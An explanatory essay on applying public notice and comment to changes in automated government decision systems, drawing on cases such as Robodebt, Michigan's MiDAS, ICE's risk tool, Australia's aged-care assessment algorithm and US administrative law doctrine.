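# Public notice and comment before automated systems change policy

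## How a software change becomes a policy change

Notice and comment is a procedure for making public rules. An agency publishes its proposal, anyone can comment on it, and the agency responds to the significant points before it decides. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made this the usual way to create a binding federal rule, and the states have similar procedures.

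Notice and comment developed around written rules, but automated systems now determine much of how an office treats people. These systems are software, ranging from fixed formulas to machine-learning models, that makes or shapes decisions about many people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Staff can change such software without changing the written rule, so the proposal is that agencies, and perhaps companies, should announce some of these changes in advance and take comments on them too.

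### One point on a scale

In a hypothetical example, a state pays for help at home for 50,000 elderly and disabled people. Its regulation entitles people to this help if the department assesses them as having a substantial need for care. A nurse visits and fills in a questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a score between 0 and 100. A line of code then approves any case that scores 60 or more, a cutoff that does not appear in the regulation.

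A programmer raises the cutoff score from 60 to 61 on instructions from the budget office. If 1,900 people have a score of exactly 60, the next monthly run closes their cases, even though none of them has got better, no nurse has changed an answer, and the wording of the regulation is the same.

That is a policy change, meaning a change in how an office treats a whole class of cases, whether through a written rule or through software. Because nobody told the 1,900 beforehand, it is also a silent update, meaning a change to an automated system that alters outcomes without an announcement to those affected. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term in nearly the same sense for commercial AI models, but its definition depends on whether the provider discloses the change at all. A person about to lose home care needs to hear of the change before it happens.

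In the invented case, the regulation leaves a gap and the software fills it. Software can also contradict the written rule. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Citron described how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule made the system refuse Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Citron acknowledges that these were probably programming errors rather than agency decisions, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also attributes wrong rules in benefits software mostly to mistake or inattention.

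The cause made no difference to the patients, but it matters a great deal for a duty of notice, because an agency can announce only the changes it knows it is making.

### Four kinds of change

A change to a formula or threshold is the easiest to describe, because there is an old number and a new one. One example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). In 1981 Congress lowered the share of earnings that officials ignored when calculating a household's food stamps, from 20 per cent to 18. For a household earning $1,000 a month, the ignored amount fell from $200 to $180. The change applied to more than 16,000 Massachusetts households with earnings. Congress made it openly, by statute, but the same two-point edit in a benefits computer would have cut the same families' food stamps by the same amount.

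Other changes alter the options staff may choose without changing any formula. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool when its officers decide whether to detain someone. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. Then the agency removed "release". The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security told the news site Quartz it had made the change to fit an executive order on border security.

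Officers could still release people, but according to the NYCLU, the New York civil liberties group that later sought the records, they now had to override the tool by hand, departing from its output. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* uses the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect, and finds that releases fell from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. The override therefore preserved about half the releases, which was far from enough to cancel the change.

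Software can limit the reasoning staff can use as well as the outcomes they can reach. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that disability examiners must use for initial claims to the Social Security Administration. In one version, the agency configured the program to stop examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on a particular medical-vocational rule, without amending the regulation. Talbert accepts that this is a weaker example than the ICE one. If examiners had been using that rule by mistake, the block may simply have made them follow the regulation better.

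Retraining a machine-learning system may change its results without changing a line of code. Instead of writing the rule themselves, staff run past cases through a training procedure that adjusts many internal weights until the outputs fit those cases. When they retrain on newer cases, most of the weights shift a little. A printout of the old and new weights would be useless to almost every reader, but the agency can run both versions on the same files and count how many results differ.

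*Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state benefits agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Such an agency may have no readable statement of the rules its system applies, before or after an update. To address this, Caputo proposes a legal trigger for what he calls a material model change, which would specify when an update amounts to amending the rule and so needs a procedure.

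Finally, the change may come from a component supplied by a vendor. Private firms have long built much of this software. In Colorado, state programmers wrote the tables that held the policy, while the contractor EDS built the engine that applied them. Today an agency may rent a language model over the internet and call it by name, and the vendor can replace the model without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has moved it through several versions. An agency that relies on such a name could see its decisions change even though its own staff had changed nothing.

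This is partly avoidable. All nine AI developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, and five document a way to keep using a fixed version. But only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. An agency that has not asked for a fixed version may therefore be unable to give notice of a change, because it learns of it no sooner than the public does.

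### Why an appeal does not reveal that the rule has moved

When the department in the invented case closes a file, it sends the person a letter. This is individual notice, a message to one person explaining a decision in their own case. Public notice is given to everyone before a change takes effect and explains what will change and why.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions requires organisations to notify individuals that they use such technology in consequential decisions and to make specific disclosures after an adverse outcome, according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. As summarised, neither duty requires organisations to announce that the system is about to change.

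Suppose one of the 1,900, a woman with a score of 60, appeals. The hearing officer confirms that the nurse recorded her answers correctly, that they add up to 60, and that 60 is below the cut-off. She loses because an appeal tests whether the office applied its rule to her properly, and it did. If her letter says only that she no longer meets the required level of care, she is more likely to suspect the nurse than the software. The other 1,899 are in the same position, each with a separate letter, and only someone who can look at the files together can see the pattern.

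Citron gives a harder example, in which the appellant cannot tell what kind of error to allege. A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Colorado's system does not classify her as homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives. The result may also depend on the caseworker's answer to a question about whether she was a "beggar", which the system required although no federal or state policy did. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to trust a computer's result, so someone who cannot reconstruct the calculation starts at a disadvantage.

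American law has traditionally given a person a hearing when a decision depends on facts about them. When an agency makes a rule for a large number of people, individual hearings would be unworkable, so the public gets a chance to take part in the rulemaking instead. Citron's central complaint is that automated systems decide individual cases and make rules at the same time, without the safeguards of either process.

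*Atkins v. Parker* concerned a general change that was made publicly. Food stamp regulations distinguished an "adverse action", based on the facts of one household, from a "mass change" affecting much of the caseload. Massachusetts sent households a general notice that the earnings deduction had fallen and that their benefits would shrink or stop, without stating the size of each household's reduction. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough because Congress had made the cut, and "the legislative process provides all the process that is due". That reasoning depends on an open vote, so it is hard to see how it would apply to a cut-off that a programmer changed without one.

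### Notice and comment, step by step

The federal procedure is the usual model for public notice with a right to reply. The account below mainly follows *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

1. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It states its legal authority, what the rule is about, why it wants the change and what effect it expects. If the rule is "significant", a category that includes changes to entitlements, a White House office reviews it first and the agency must prepare a cost-benefit analysis.
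2. The public comments in writing, usually for 30 to 90 days. The statute sets no minimum. A standing executive order recommends at least 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones. Courts have not settled on one test of significance, but a federal appeals court has offered a useful one: the comment raises a relevant point which, if the agency accepted it, would require a change to the proposal.
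4. The agency publishes its final decision with reasons. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people could have seen it coming, and it normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.
5. Anyone with standing to sue can ask a court to review the rule. The court can send it back if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which includes a failure to deal with serious objections. As the Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* points out, challengers can litigate only points that someone raised in the comments.

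Under a notice-and-comment requirement, the home care department would have to publish the move from 60 to 61 before making it. A nurses' association might then comment that two nurses visiting the same patient often differ by three or four points, so which side of the cut-off a patient falls on depends partly on which nurse visited. The department could still choose 61, but it would have to explain why the objection did not change its decision, and a judge could read the explanation.

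Agencies often ask for informal feedback before they file a draft rule. The Colorado Attorney General's Office took early feedback on rules under the state's new automated-decision law until 13 July 2026, filed a draft on 11 August and then invited formal comments.

The procedure can be very slow. Caputo's example is the federal air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. A national pollution limit is close to the extreme, and few software updates would draw a comparable response. The Knight Institute essay raises a different concern, that well-funded groups dominate the comments while people with less money or expertise stay away, especially when the subject is technical. US law also lets agencies skip the procedure in several circumstances, including for "good cause".

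### What an impact assessment adds

Most readers learn very little from a notice that the cut-off will move from 60 to 61, even if it is accurate. An impact assessment gives commenters specific findings to dispute. It is a written study of whom a system affects and how, made before an agency uses or changes the system. For the home care programme, staff would run the old and new versions over the same 50,000 files and report that 1,900 people would lose help, how many of them live alone, and what other care they could get.

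It can also uncover changes that nobody intended. According to Citron, a 2005 audit in Colorado found that EDS had not assessed the system's risks for legal and regulatory compliance. Comparing the system's results with the law before launch would probably have revealed at least the cruder errors. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests, as a starting point for discussion, that the law could limit public bodies to systems that can be audited and have been properly assessed for risks.

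### Who has power over the change

In public benefits, the agency that runs the programme usually controls the software, within limits that a legislature sets. The agency may have delegated much of the practical control to a contractor, but it is still responsible for the result, and notice and comment was designed for such bodies.

Electricity, gas and water are different because a company typically runs the service while a public regulator approves its prices and terms. The utility files these in a tariff, a published document that binds it. This arrangement descends from railway regulation. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and Caputo explains that judges and legislatures had been too slow and inexpert to handle rail rates themselves. A utility must apply to the regulator to change its tariff, but software that works outside the tariff, such as a program that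 picks which overdue accounts to pursue first, may never come before the regulator.

On a platform such as an online marketplace or a ride-hailing app, the company writes the terms, runs the software and decides when to change it, except where a statute or contract restricts it. Sellers and drivers may depend on the platform's ranking for their income but have no proposal to read and no one obliged to answer them. Outsiders may also find it hard to check for changes themselves. Six of the nine AI developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or ban certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage independent testing.

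An agency, a regulator and a company will not all use the same procedure, and nobody proposes a 60-day comment period for every bug fix. Each needs rules on which changes to announce, to whom and how early, and on what duty it has to answer people who object.

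## Harm from unannounced changes to government systems

In the invented home care programme, 1,900 people lose their help when the cut-off moves from 60 to 61. They would still lose it if the department had announced the change widely six months earlier. Suffering after an unannounced update is therefore not enough to show that people needed notice, since they may have needed a better system or a lawful one.

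### Separating the system from the silence

One way to separate the harm caused by a system from the harm caused by not announcing it is to imagine the same change, with the same software and start date, but with a public notice some months before. Any harm that the notice would have prevented can be attributed to the lack of notice, and the rest to the system.

A few months' warning would prevent some of the harm to the 1,900 people whose help stopped. A daughter could change her shifts, or a couple could put money aside for a private carer. People would also know why they had lost their help, so they would not spend the appeal period arguing about the nurse's arithmetic.

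The harm from losing the chance to object is harder to assess. The lack of notice caused the whole loss if the nurses' association would have persuaded the department to drop the new cut-off, but almost none of it if the department would have read the letter and gone ahead anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened with notice, but most unannounced changes eventually come to light, and people object then. An office or court that gives way soon afterwards would probably have done so earlier too, while notice seems unlikely to have changed the minds of officials who hold out for years against loud objections.

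### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home, the Australian government's programme of subsidised care for older people in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Davy explains in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that fixed rules turn the answers into scores and sort the person into one of eight funding classifications. The classification depends on what the person can do, how far existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case harder. A separate algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

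HelloCare (2025) reported that a May 2025 guide let assessment staff accept or adjust the tool's result. By November, staff could no longer adjust the funding level for ongoing help at home, even when they thought it was plainly wrong. Officials later told a Senate hearing that the government had decided on this change in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If so, the government had decided to remove the power to adjust results about a year before the guide described it.

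The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) has since released papers under freedom of information law that show whom it planned to tell. A draft email for 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, lists the limit on overrides sixth among eight changes to the assessment manual, after an item on emergency residential care. Staff also had a script for telephoning the assessment organisations that day. The email and script both present the limit as a clarification, but the question-and-answer sheet that went with the script prepares staff for a question that begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

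The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term care and residential care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations that employ the assessors. The department changed the policy mainly through an instruction and the threat of contract discussions, so someone looking only for changed code could have missed it.

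HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) states that the power was removed without consultation or announcement. That seems right for older people and their families, but assessment organisations had about a day's warning, if staff made the calls as planned. The department could also point to the public Aged Care Rules 2025, which it read as leaving assessors no choice. But an official noted in an internal email that the Rules omitted the regression equations behind the compounding factors, so even a careful reader could not have worked out a result.

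#### What the trial had tested

The department ran a three-month trial in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, then reviewed the data, mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a classification that would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to do without a human decision-maker.

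The Nationals (2026), an opposition party, report that officials confirmed at a Senate hearing that the algorithm now in use had no live trial before launch. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives the same account and adds that nobody consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed. The department responds that it trialled the questions in 22,000 assessments and used more than 200,000 other assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because the department had trialled the questions but had not tried this version of the algorithm in live assessments.

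#### The harm and the defence

According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission by the sector's official watchdog, the aged care assessment algorithm gives too much weight early on to physical function. A person with dementia who is physically able to shower may count as independent, even if showering alone is unsafe. The Inspector-General has heard of people who felt they had to enter residential care because their funding fell so far short. Ageing Australia, an industry body, claims to have more than 150 examples of wrong results, as Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports.

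Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, up from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had closed 606 of the 989. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The outcomes of the other 65 are not explained. Of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a decision on the merits, 59 per cent succeeded.

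That figure is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and some successes may reflect a wrong answer on the form. A new law and heavy press coverage probably also increased the number of requests. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the tool but did not establish how often it was wrong.

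The department has a serious argument for limiting discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of packages at level four, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also linked over-allocation to A$4 billion in unspent funds. The minister, Sam Rae, has described A$4 billion as incorrectly allocated, which is a stronger claim, since money can go unspent for other reasons, such as a shortage of carers. Letting assessors override results freely could bring back some of the inconsistency, but that does not mean they should have no override at all.

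#### What followed, and what notice would have changed

The Ombudsman announced an investigation of automated aged care assessments in mid-April 2026 (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In June the government let assessors correct genuine errors in finished assessments and created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. It also began a three-month review of the assessment tool, but excluded human oversight from it (Egan, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, 2026).

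On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, which only the governing Labor Party opposed. That morning Rae promised legislation to let an assessment delegate, who signs off the result, escalate a case to the head of the department. The head could then use discretion, though Rae expected this to matter for only a small number of people. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, also reports Rae's claim that the Senate's bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits, but calls it unsubstantiated.

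The Ombudsman found in a report on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation route. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report in the first half of that year.

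A Senate committee that had been examining Support at Home since November 2025 agreed with the Ombudsman. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported on 26 November that the committee wanted clinicians to be able to override the algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes this as a call for immediate legislation and sensibly cautions that an override would not fix the underlying scoring.

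Notice would not have prevented most of the harm here, because a person with dementia who scores too low gets too little care whether or not the government announced the scoring. But the lack of notice did harm too. The department did not reassess people already receiving packages when it moved them to the new programme, so a family that had known the rules in May 2025 might have sought an assessment before November. Many families doing this at once would have lengthened the queue, which is an argument against long notice. Families assessed later could have made sure that the need for supervision appeared in the scored answers, since the algorithm does not read the assessor's free-text notes.

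The larger loss was probably the chance to object. The government had about eighteen months between the budget decision and the launch, ample time for geriatricians and assessors to ask for a live trial. Once they learned of the change, their complaints won partial concessions within eight months. But the government has kept the central rule despite a watchdog's criticism, a Senate defeat and an Ombudsman's report. Earlier notice might well have made the error-correction and escalation routes available from the first day, but it seems much less likely that it would have saved the override.

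### The US detention tool

ICE removed "release" from its risk-assessment tool in 2017 without announcing the change. The public learned of it about a year later, when Reuters reported it in June 2018.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, which found that releases fell by half, attributes the drop to the change in the system because the drop was sudden. This inference is reasonable if officers arrested similar people just before and just after the change, but something else may have changed at the same time, such as an instruction from headquarters.

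The fall was far steeper in New York. Records that NYCLU obtained show that the local ICE office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the tool rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 per cent from then until September 2019. These figures cover low-risk people in one office, while the study covers all decisions, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, a drop that large suggests that something besides the missing option contributed to it.

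In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleging that the New York field office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a blanket policy of refusing to release detained people. On 31 March Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to stop applying such a policy while the case went on. He reasoned that immigration law required officers to consider each person individually, and that the detained people were likely to show that the office had stopped doing so. That requirement would have applied even if the office had announced the policy in advance.

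Notice also would not have helped most people prepare, since few of them expected to be arrested. Critical comments would probably not have changed the administration's mind, because it had openly ordered more detention in January 2017.

The lack of notice did harm mainly by delaying a remedy. People spent nearly three years under the changed practice before a court intervened, though the court acted within about five weeks of the complaint. Part of the reason, according to Talbert, is that when software removes an option, the record that reaches a judge contains no trace of it, so the judge has no cause to ask why the official did not choose it. But a bare announcement in 2017 might not have prevented all of the delay. Some twenty months passed between the Reuters report and the lawsuit, and the lawyers' most telling evidence was the release rates. A notice that predicted how many fewer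 people the agency would release, followed by regular figures, would have helped them far more than a notice that only mentioned the deleted menu option.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The purchase was public, but the change that mattered to claimants was that the agency could now use software to find them guilty of fraud without a staff member looking at the case.

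A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, including on claims several years old. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

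Some of the mismatches arose because employers report wages by the quarter, and MiDAS sometimes spread that total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings when she claims benefits in the second half. Spreading her wages evenly assigns her $500 for every week, including the weeks when she had no work, which makes her truthful report look false.

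The findings came to light as claimants took their letters to legal clinics and unions. A group of them sued in April 2015, and the agency ended fully automatic findings later that year. In 2017 the agency completed its own review of 40,195 findings that the system had made alone and judged about 85 per cent of them wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and about 44 per cent of those were wrong too. The widely quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

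The system harmed people by falsely accusing them of fraud, and no announcement would have made that acceptable. Still, public notice could have prevented much of this harm at little cost. People who heard on the local news that the agency was re-examining old claims would have had a reason to log in before the ten days ran out. If the agency had published its method and invited comments, almost anyone who had worked in payroll or legal aid could have spotted the problem with spreading wages. The agency gave up automatic findings within months of the lawsuit, which suggests that an earlier objection would have had some effect.

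Notice could not have helped people recover evidence they no longer had. MiDAS reviewed claims from years earlier, so a warning in 2013 would have come too late for someone who had thrown away a payslip in 2010.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt made the same mistake on a much larger scale. Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, the agency asked them to explain. If the person gave no explanation, or one the agency rejected, it could treat the average as fact and demand money back. Officials had used averaging before, but under Robodebt they used it far more widely and left recipients to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from 2010 or 2011.

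The scheme began in 2015 and went online in 2016. Davy points out that Centrelink sent debt notices with no human involvement in the individual case, whereas in aged care an assessor still interviews each older person. Davy sees a closer parallel in the tools that Australia's disability insurance scheme is adopting to set budgets.

The government's May 2015 budget announced a drive to recover overpayments and the savings it hoped to make. It did not explain that officials would treat a person's average income as proof of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the proposal to Cabinet also left out averaging and indicated that no new legislation was necessary, even though lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be consistent with the law.

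Recipients and journalists exposed Centrelink's averaging method around the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. Centrelink did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. The agency kept using the method until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The court later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

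The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's first investigation in 2017. This matters for public notice because it means people inside the government already had the objection in writing and worked to keep it from an outsider who asked.

An accurate public notice in 2015 might have brought the protests forward by a year or more and spared the people Centrelink pursued in the meantime. Notice alone would probably not have achieved more. The averaging was front-page news from early 2017, and welfare groups and academics had explained what was wrong with it, yet the scheme ran for nearly three more years. A duty to publish the legal authority for the change and answer objections would have been harder to evade, particularly if people could have challenged a poor answer in court. Officials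 could still have claimed that averaging was lawful, as they did for years, but they would have had to name the provision that allowed it.

Two of the commission's 57 recommendations bear directly on automated decisions. It recommended that agencies offer a clear route to review, explain their systems in plain language, and publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that a body monitor and audit such decisions. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the health department had complied with neither recommendation in its aged care assessments. The department had published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October, eleven months after the tool began deciding people's funding, and the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce a result from that information.

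## When United States law requires notice and comment

A US federal agency that wanted to treat average income as proof of earnings, as Centrelink did, might have to propose the change publicly and answer objections first. That would depend on whether the change is a rule, whether that kind of rule needs notice and comment, whether an exemption applies, and whether another statute requires notice anyway.

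The Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies. State law or particular federal statutes govern state programmes, and courts in Arkansas and Idaho have enforced notice requirements for state care formulas. To see how the federal tests work, suppose a federal department runs the invented home care programme.

### Is the change a rule?

The Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that is designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, including one that sets future rates and prices. A new cut-off score easily fits this definition because it applies to everyone from the next monthly run and puts a number on the regulation's phrase "substantial need".

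Agencies have sometimes argued that a formula is only a way of collecting facts. The Labor Department made this argument to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980). Congress had created an emergency jobs programme and divided most of the money by a fixed formula, based on how many unemployed people lived in each area, but it left the counting to the department.

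The department had long estimated unemployment from the states' unemployment insurance records. In the 1970s it switched to a monthly household survey wherever the sample was large enough and kept the old method elsewhere. It also added a correction, called "Balance of State", for states where the combined county figures did not match the survey's state total. For example, if the survey found 100,000 unemployed people in a state, 70,000 of them in the large counties, that left 30,000 for the small counties. If the estimate from insurance records for the small counties was 40,000, the department would cut their figures by a quarter because it trusted the survey more.

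Maryland learned of the correction from a telegram that Washington sent to the department's regional office in January 1975 and a memorandum that followed. The state estimated that its formula money had fallen from $2,359,336 to $979,116, enough for 122 jobs instead of 294. It later received discretionary money that more than covered the loss, but the court heard the case because the department could do the same again.

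The court rejected the argument about collecting facts. The statute had fixed every other step between the unemployment count and the payment, so the department had discretion only in choosing the method, and that choice therefore implemented the law.

A retrained machine-learning model is a harder case. The definition requires an agency "statement", and an agency could argue that it states nothing new when it retrains a model, even if thousands of weights change. The reasoning in *Batterton* suggests that a court would look at how the change affects outcomes, but the court in that case could at least point to memoranda and a telegram.

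### Is it a legislative rule?

Most rules in this broad sense do not need notice and comment. The Act requires it for legislative rules, which bind in practice, and exempts three other kinds. An interpretive rule explains what a statute or regulation already means. A general statement of policy announces how an agency intends to use its discretion while leaving it free to do otherwise. A rule of procedure organises the agency's own work.

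The Act does not define any of the three. Ben Zur (2019), in *Differentiating Legislative from Nonlegislative Rules*, found six different tests in 241 appeals court decisions that tried to distinguish the two kinds of rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2025) still listed the distinction among the "abstruse (but important)" questions it had to answer in a dispute over new readings of a benefits law. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, reduce the case law to three considerations: whether the rule binds the agency's staff, whether it substantially alters people's rights and interests, and how much it adds to the existing law.

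#### Does it bind staff?

This was easy in *Batterton* because the formula left nobody room to weigh the figures differently. The D.C. Circuit compared it to federal parole guidelines that an earlier decision had held required notice and comment. The parole board still made each decision, but the guidelines were so much like a formula that they directed its judgment. The court contrasted both with criteria for auditing savings banks, which were only a statement of policy because the agency could accept an audit that did not meet them.

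In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a computer model to predict contamination from a company's waste when deciding whether to keep treating the waste as hazardous. The EPA argued that the model was only one of many tools. The same appeals court accepted that the model was "not ironclad" and left some discretion, but, as Engstrom and Ho recount, it looked closely at the model and held that it was a legislative rule.

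An agency action can bind the agency without requiring notice and comment. A 2007 case concerned agreements in which the EPA promised not to bring enforcement actions against livestock farms while it developed a way to measure their emissions. The agreements left enforcement staff no discretion, yet the court did not classify them as a legislative rule. It reasoned that if loss of discretion were enough, almost every settlement between an agency and a company would need notice and comment.

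#### Does it change what happens to people?

Almost any office procedure affects the public somehow, even its opening hours. The D.C. Circuit therefore distinguished actions that alter people's rights or interests from those that alter only how people present their case to the agency. A freeze on processing radio station applications counted as procedure, but a modified approval process for food stamp applicants and the Labor Department's new way of counting the unemployed did not.

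The best-known technology case is *EPIC v. DHS* (2011). The Transportation Security Administration had made body scanners the main screening method at many airports without notice and comment. The scanners produced an image of the passenger's body beneath the clothes. The agency called this a procedural change because passengers already had to pass through a checkpoint. The court disagreed because the scanners intruded on privacy far more than metal detectors did. Passengers could choose a pat-down instead, but they had to submit to one or the other to fly.

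The privacy group that brought the case won, but the judges left the scanners running because switching them off would have disrupted airport security. They told the agency to carry out the notice and comment procedure it had skipped. The agency published a proposal in 2013 and a final rule in 2016, nearly five years after the judgment.

#### How much does it add?

*Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which Ben Zur describes as celebrated, is a good illustration from outside computing. A regulation required people who kept dangerous animals to have structurally sound enclosures. In an internal memorandum, the department then told inspectors to insist on a perimeter fence eight feet high. The department called this an interpretation of its regulation, but Judge Richard Posner held that it was a legislative rule, because the eight-foot height could not be derived from the words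 "structurally sound", which seven or nine feet would have fitted equally well.

The home care cut-off has the same problem. Nobody can derive either 60 or 61 from "substantial need". The number also binds staff and takes help away from 1,900 people. A federal department would therefore have a weak case that the change is not a legislative rule, though it could still argue that an exemption applies.

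Colorado's incorrectly coded benefit rules need a different analysis because a programmer who miscopies a regulation has not interpreted it. The usual remedy is to enforce the regulation as written, since notice and comment could not authorise a result that the statute forbids.

#### When an agency changes its mind

An agency that can defend its software as interpretation has much more freedom to change it. The Supreme Court case *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) began when the Labor Department reversed its view on whether mortgage loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment when an agency replaced a definitive interpretation of its own regulation with a significantly different one. The Supreme Court ended that requirement because an agency that doesn't need notice and comment to issue an interpretation doesn't need it to replace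 that interpretation either.

At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan raised the concern that agencies were using interpretive rules to avoid notice and comment. But the Court declined to say how to tell interpretive rules from rules that require the procedure, so an agency can rely on *Perez* only after it has shown that its change is an interpretation.

For example, a department that had read a regulation's term "personal care" to exclude help with medication might reprogram its system to include it. If the regulation can reasonably be read either way, *Perez* probably allows the change without notice and comment, but it does not cover a department's choice of a new number.

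### When a person still makes the decision

Many systems only recommend a result or sort cases before a person sees them. The Social Security Administration uses several for which it is hard to tell whether the law requires notice and comment.

One of them, for quick disability determinations, scores each new claim on how likely it is to succeed and sends the strongest claims to a fast track. The agency put this process through notice and comment in 2006 because it had to amend its procedural regulations. But Engstrom and Ho point out that the public learned very little about the model. The agency named the kinds of information used in the score, such as medical history and treatment, and said that a claim would qualify if the model found a "high degree of probability" that the person was disabled. It did not give the threshold or explain how the model weighed the evidence.

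It is unclear whether the law required more. The threshold binds junior staff by moving cases from them to a special team, and getting money months earlier is a real benefit. But the special team still decides whether to approve each claim, the definition of disability stays the same, and people on the slow track can receive back payments if they win. Social Security's tables for judging whether someone can work went through notice and comment, even though judges can depart from them in some circumstances. Engstrom and Ho regard another of the agency's tools, which groups similar cases for staff to process together, as much closer to internal organisation.

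The agency used its eCAT program to block disability examiners from using one medical-vocational rule. The program takes examiners through the five steps of the disability test and produces the official explanation of the decision, which judges later read. The block clearly binds staff, because examiners cannot get around it. Whether it adds anything to the law depends on whether the regulation ever let examiners use the rule in the way the program blocks. If it did, the agency has narrowed the regulation for every claimant, and the block looks like a legislative rule.

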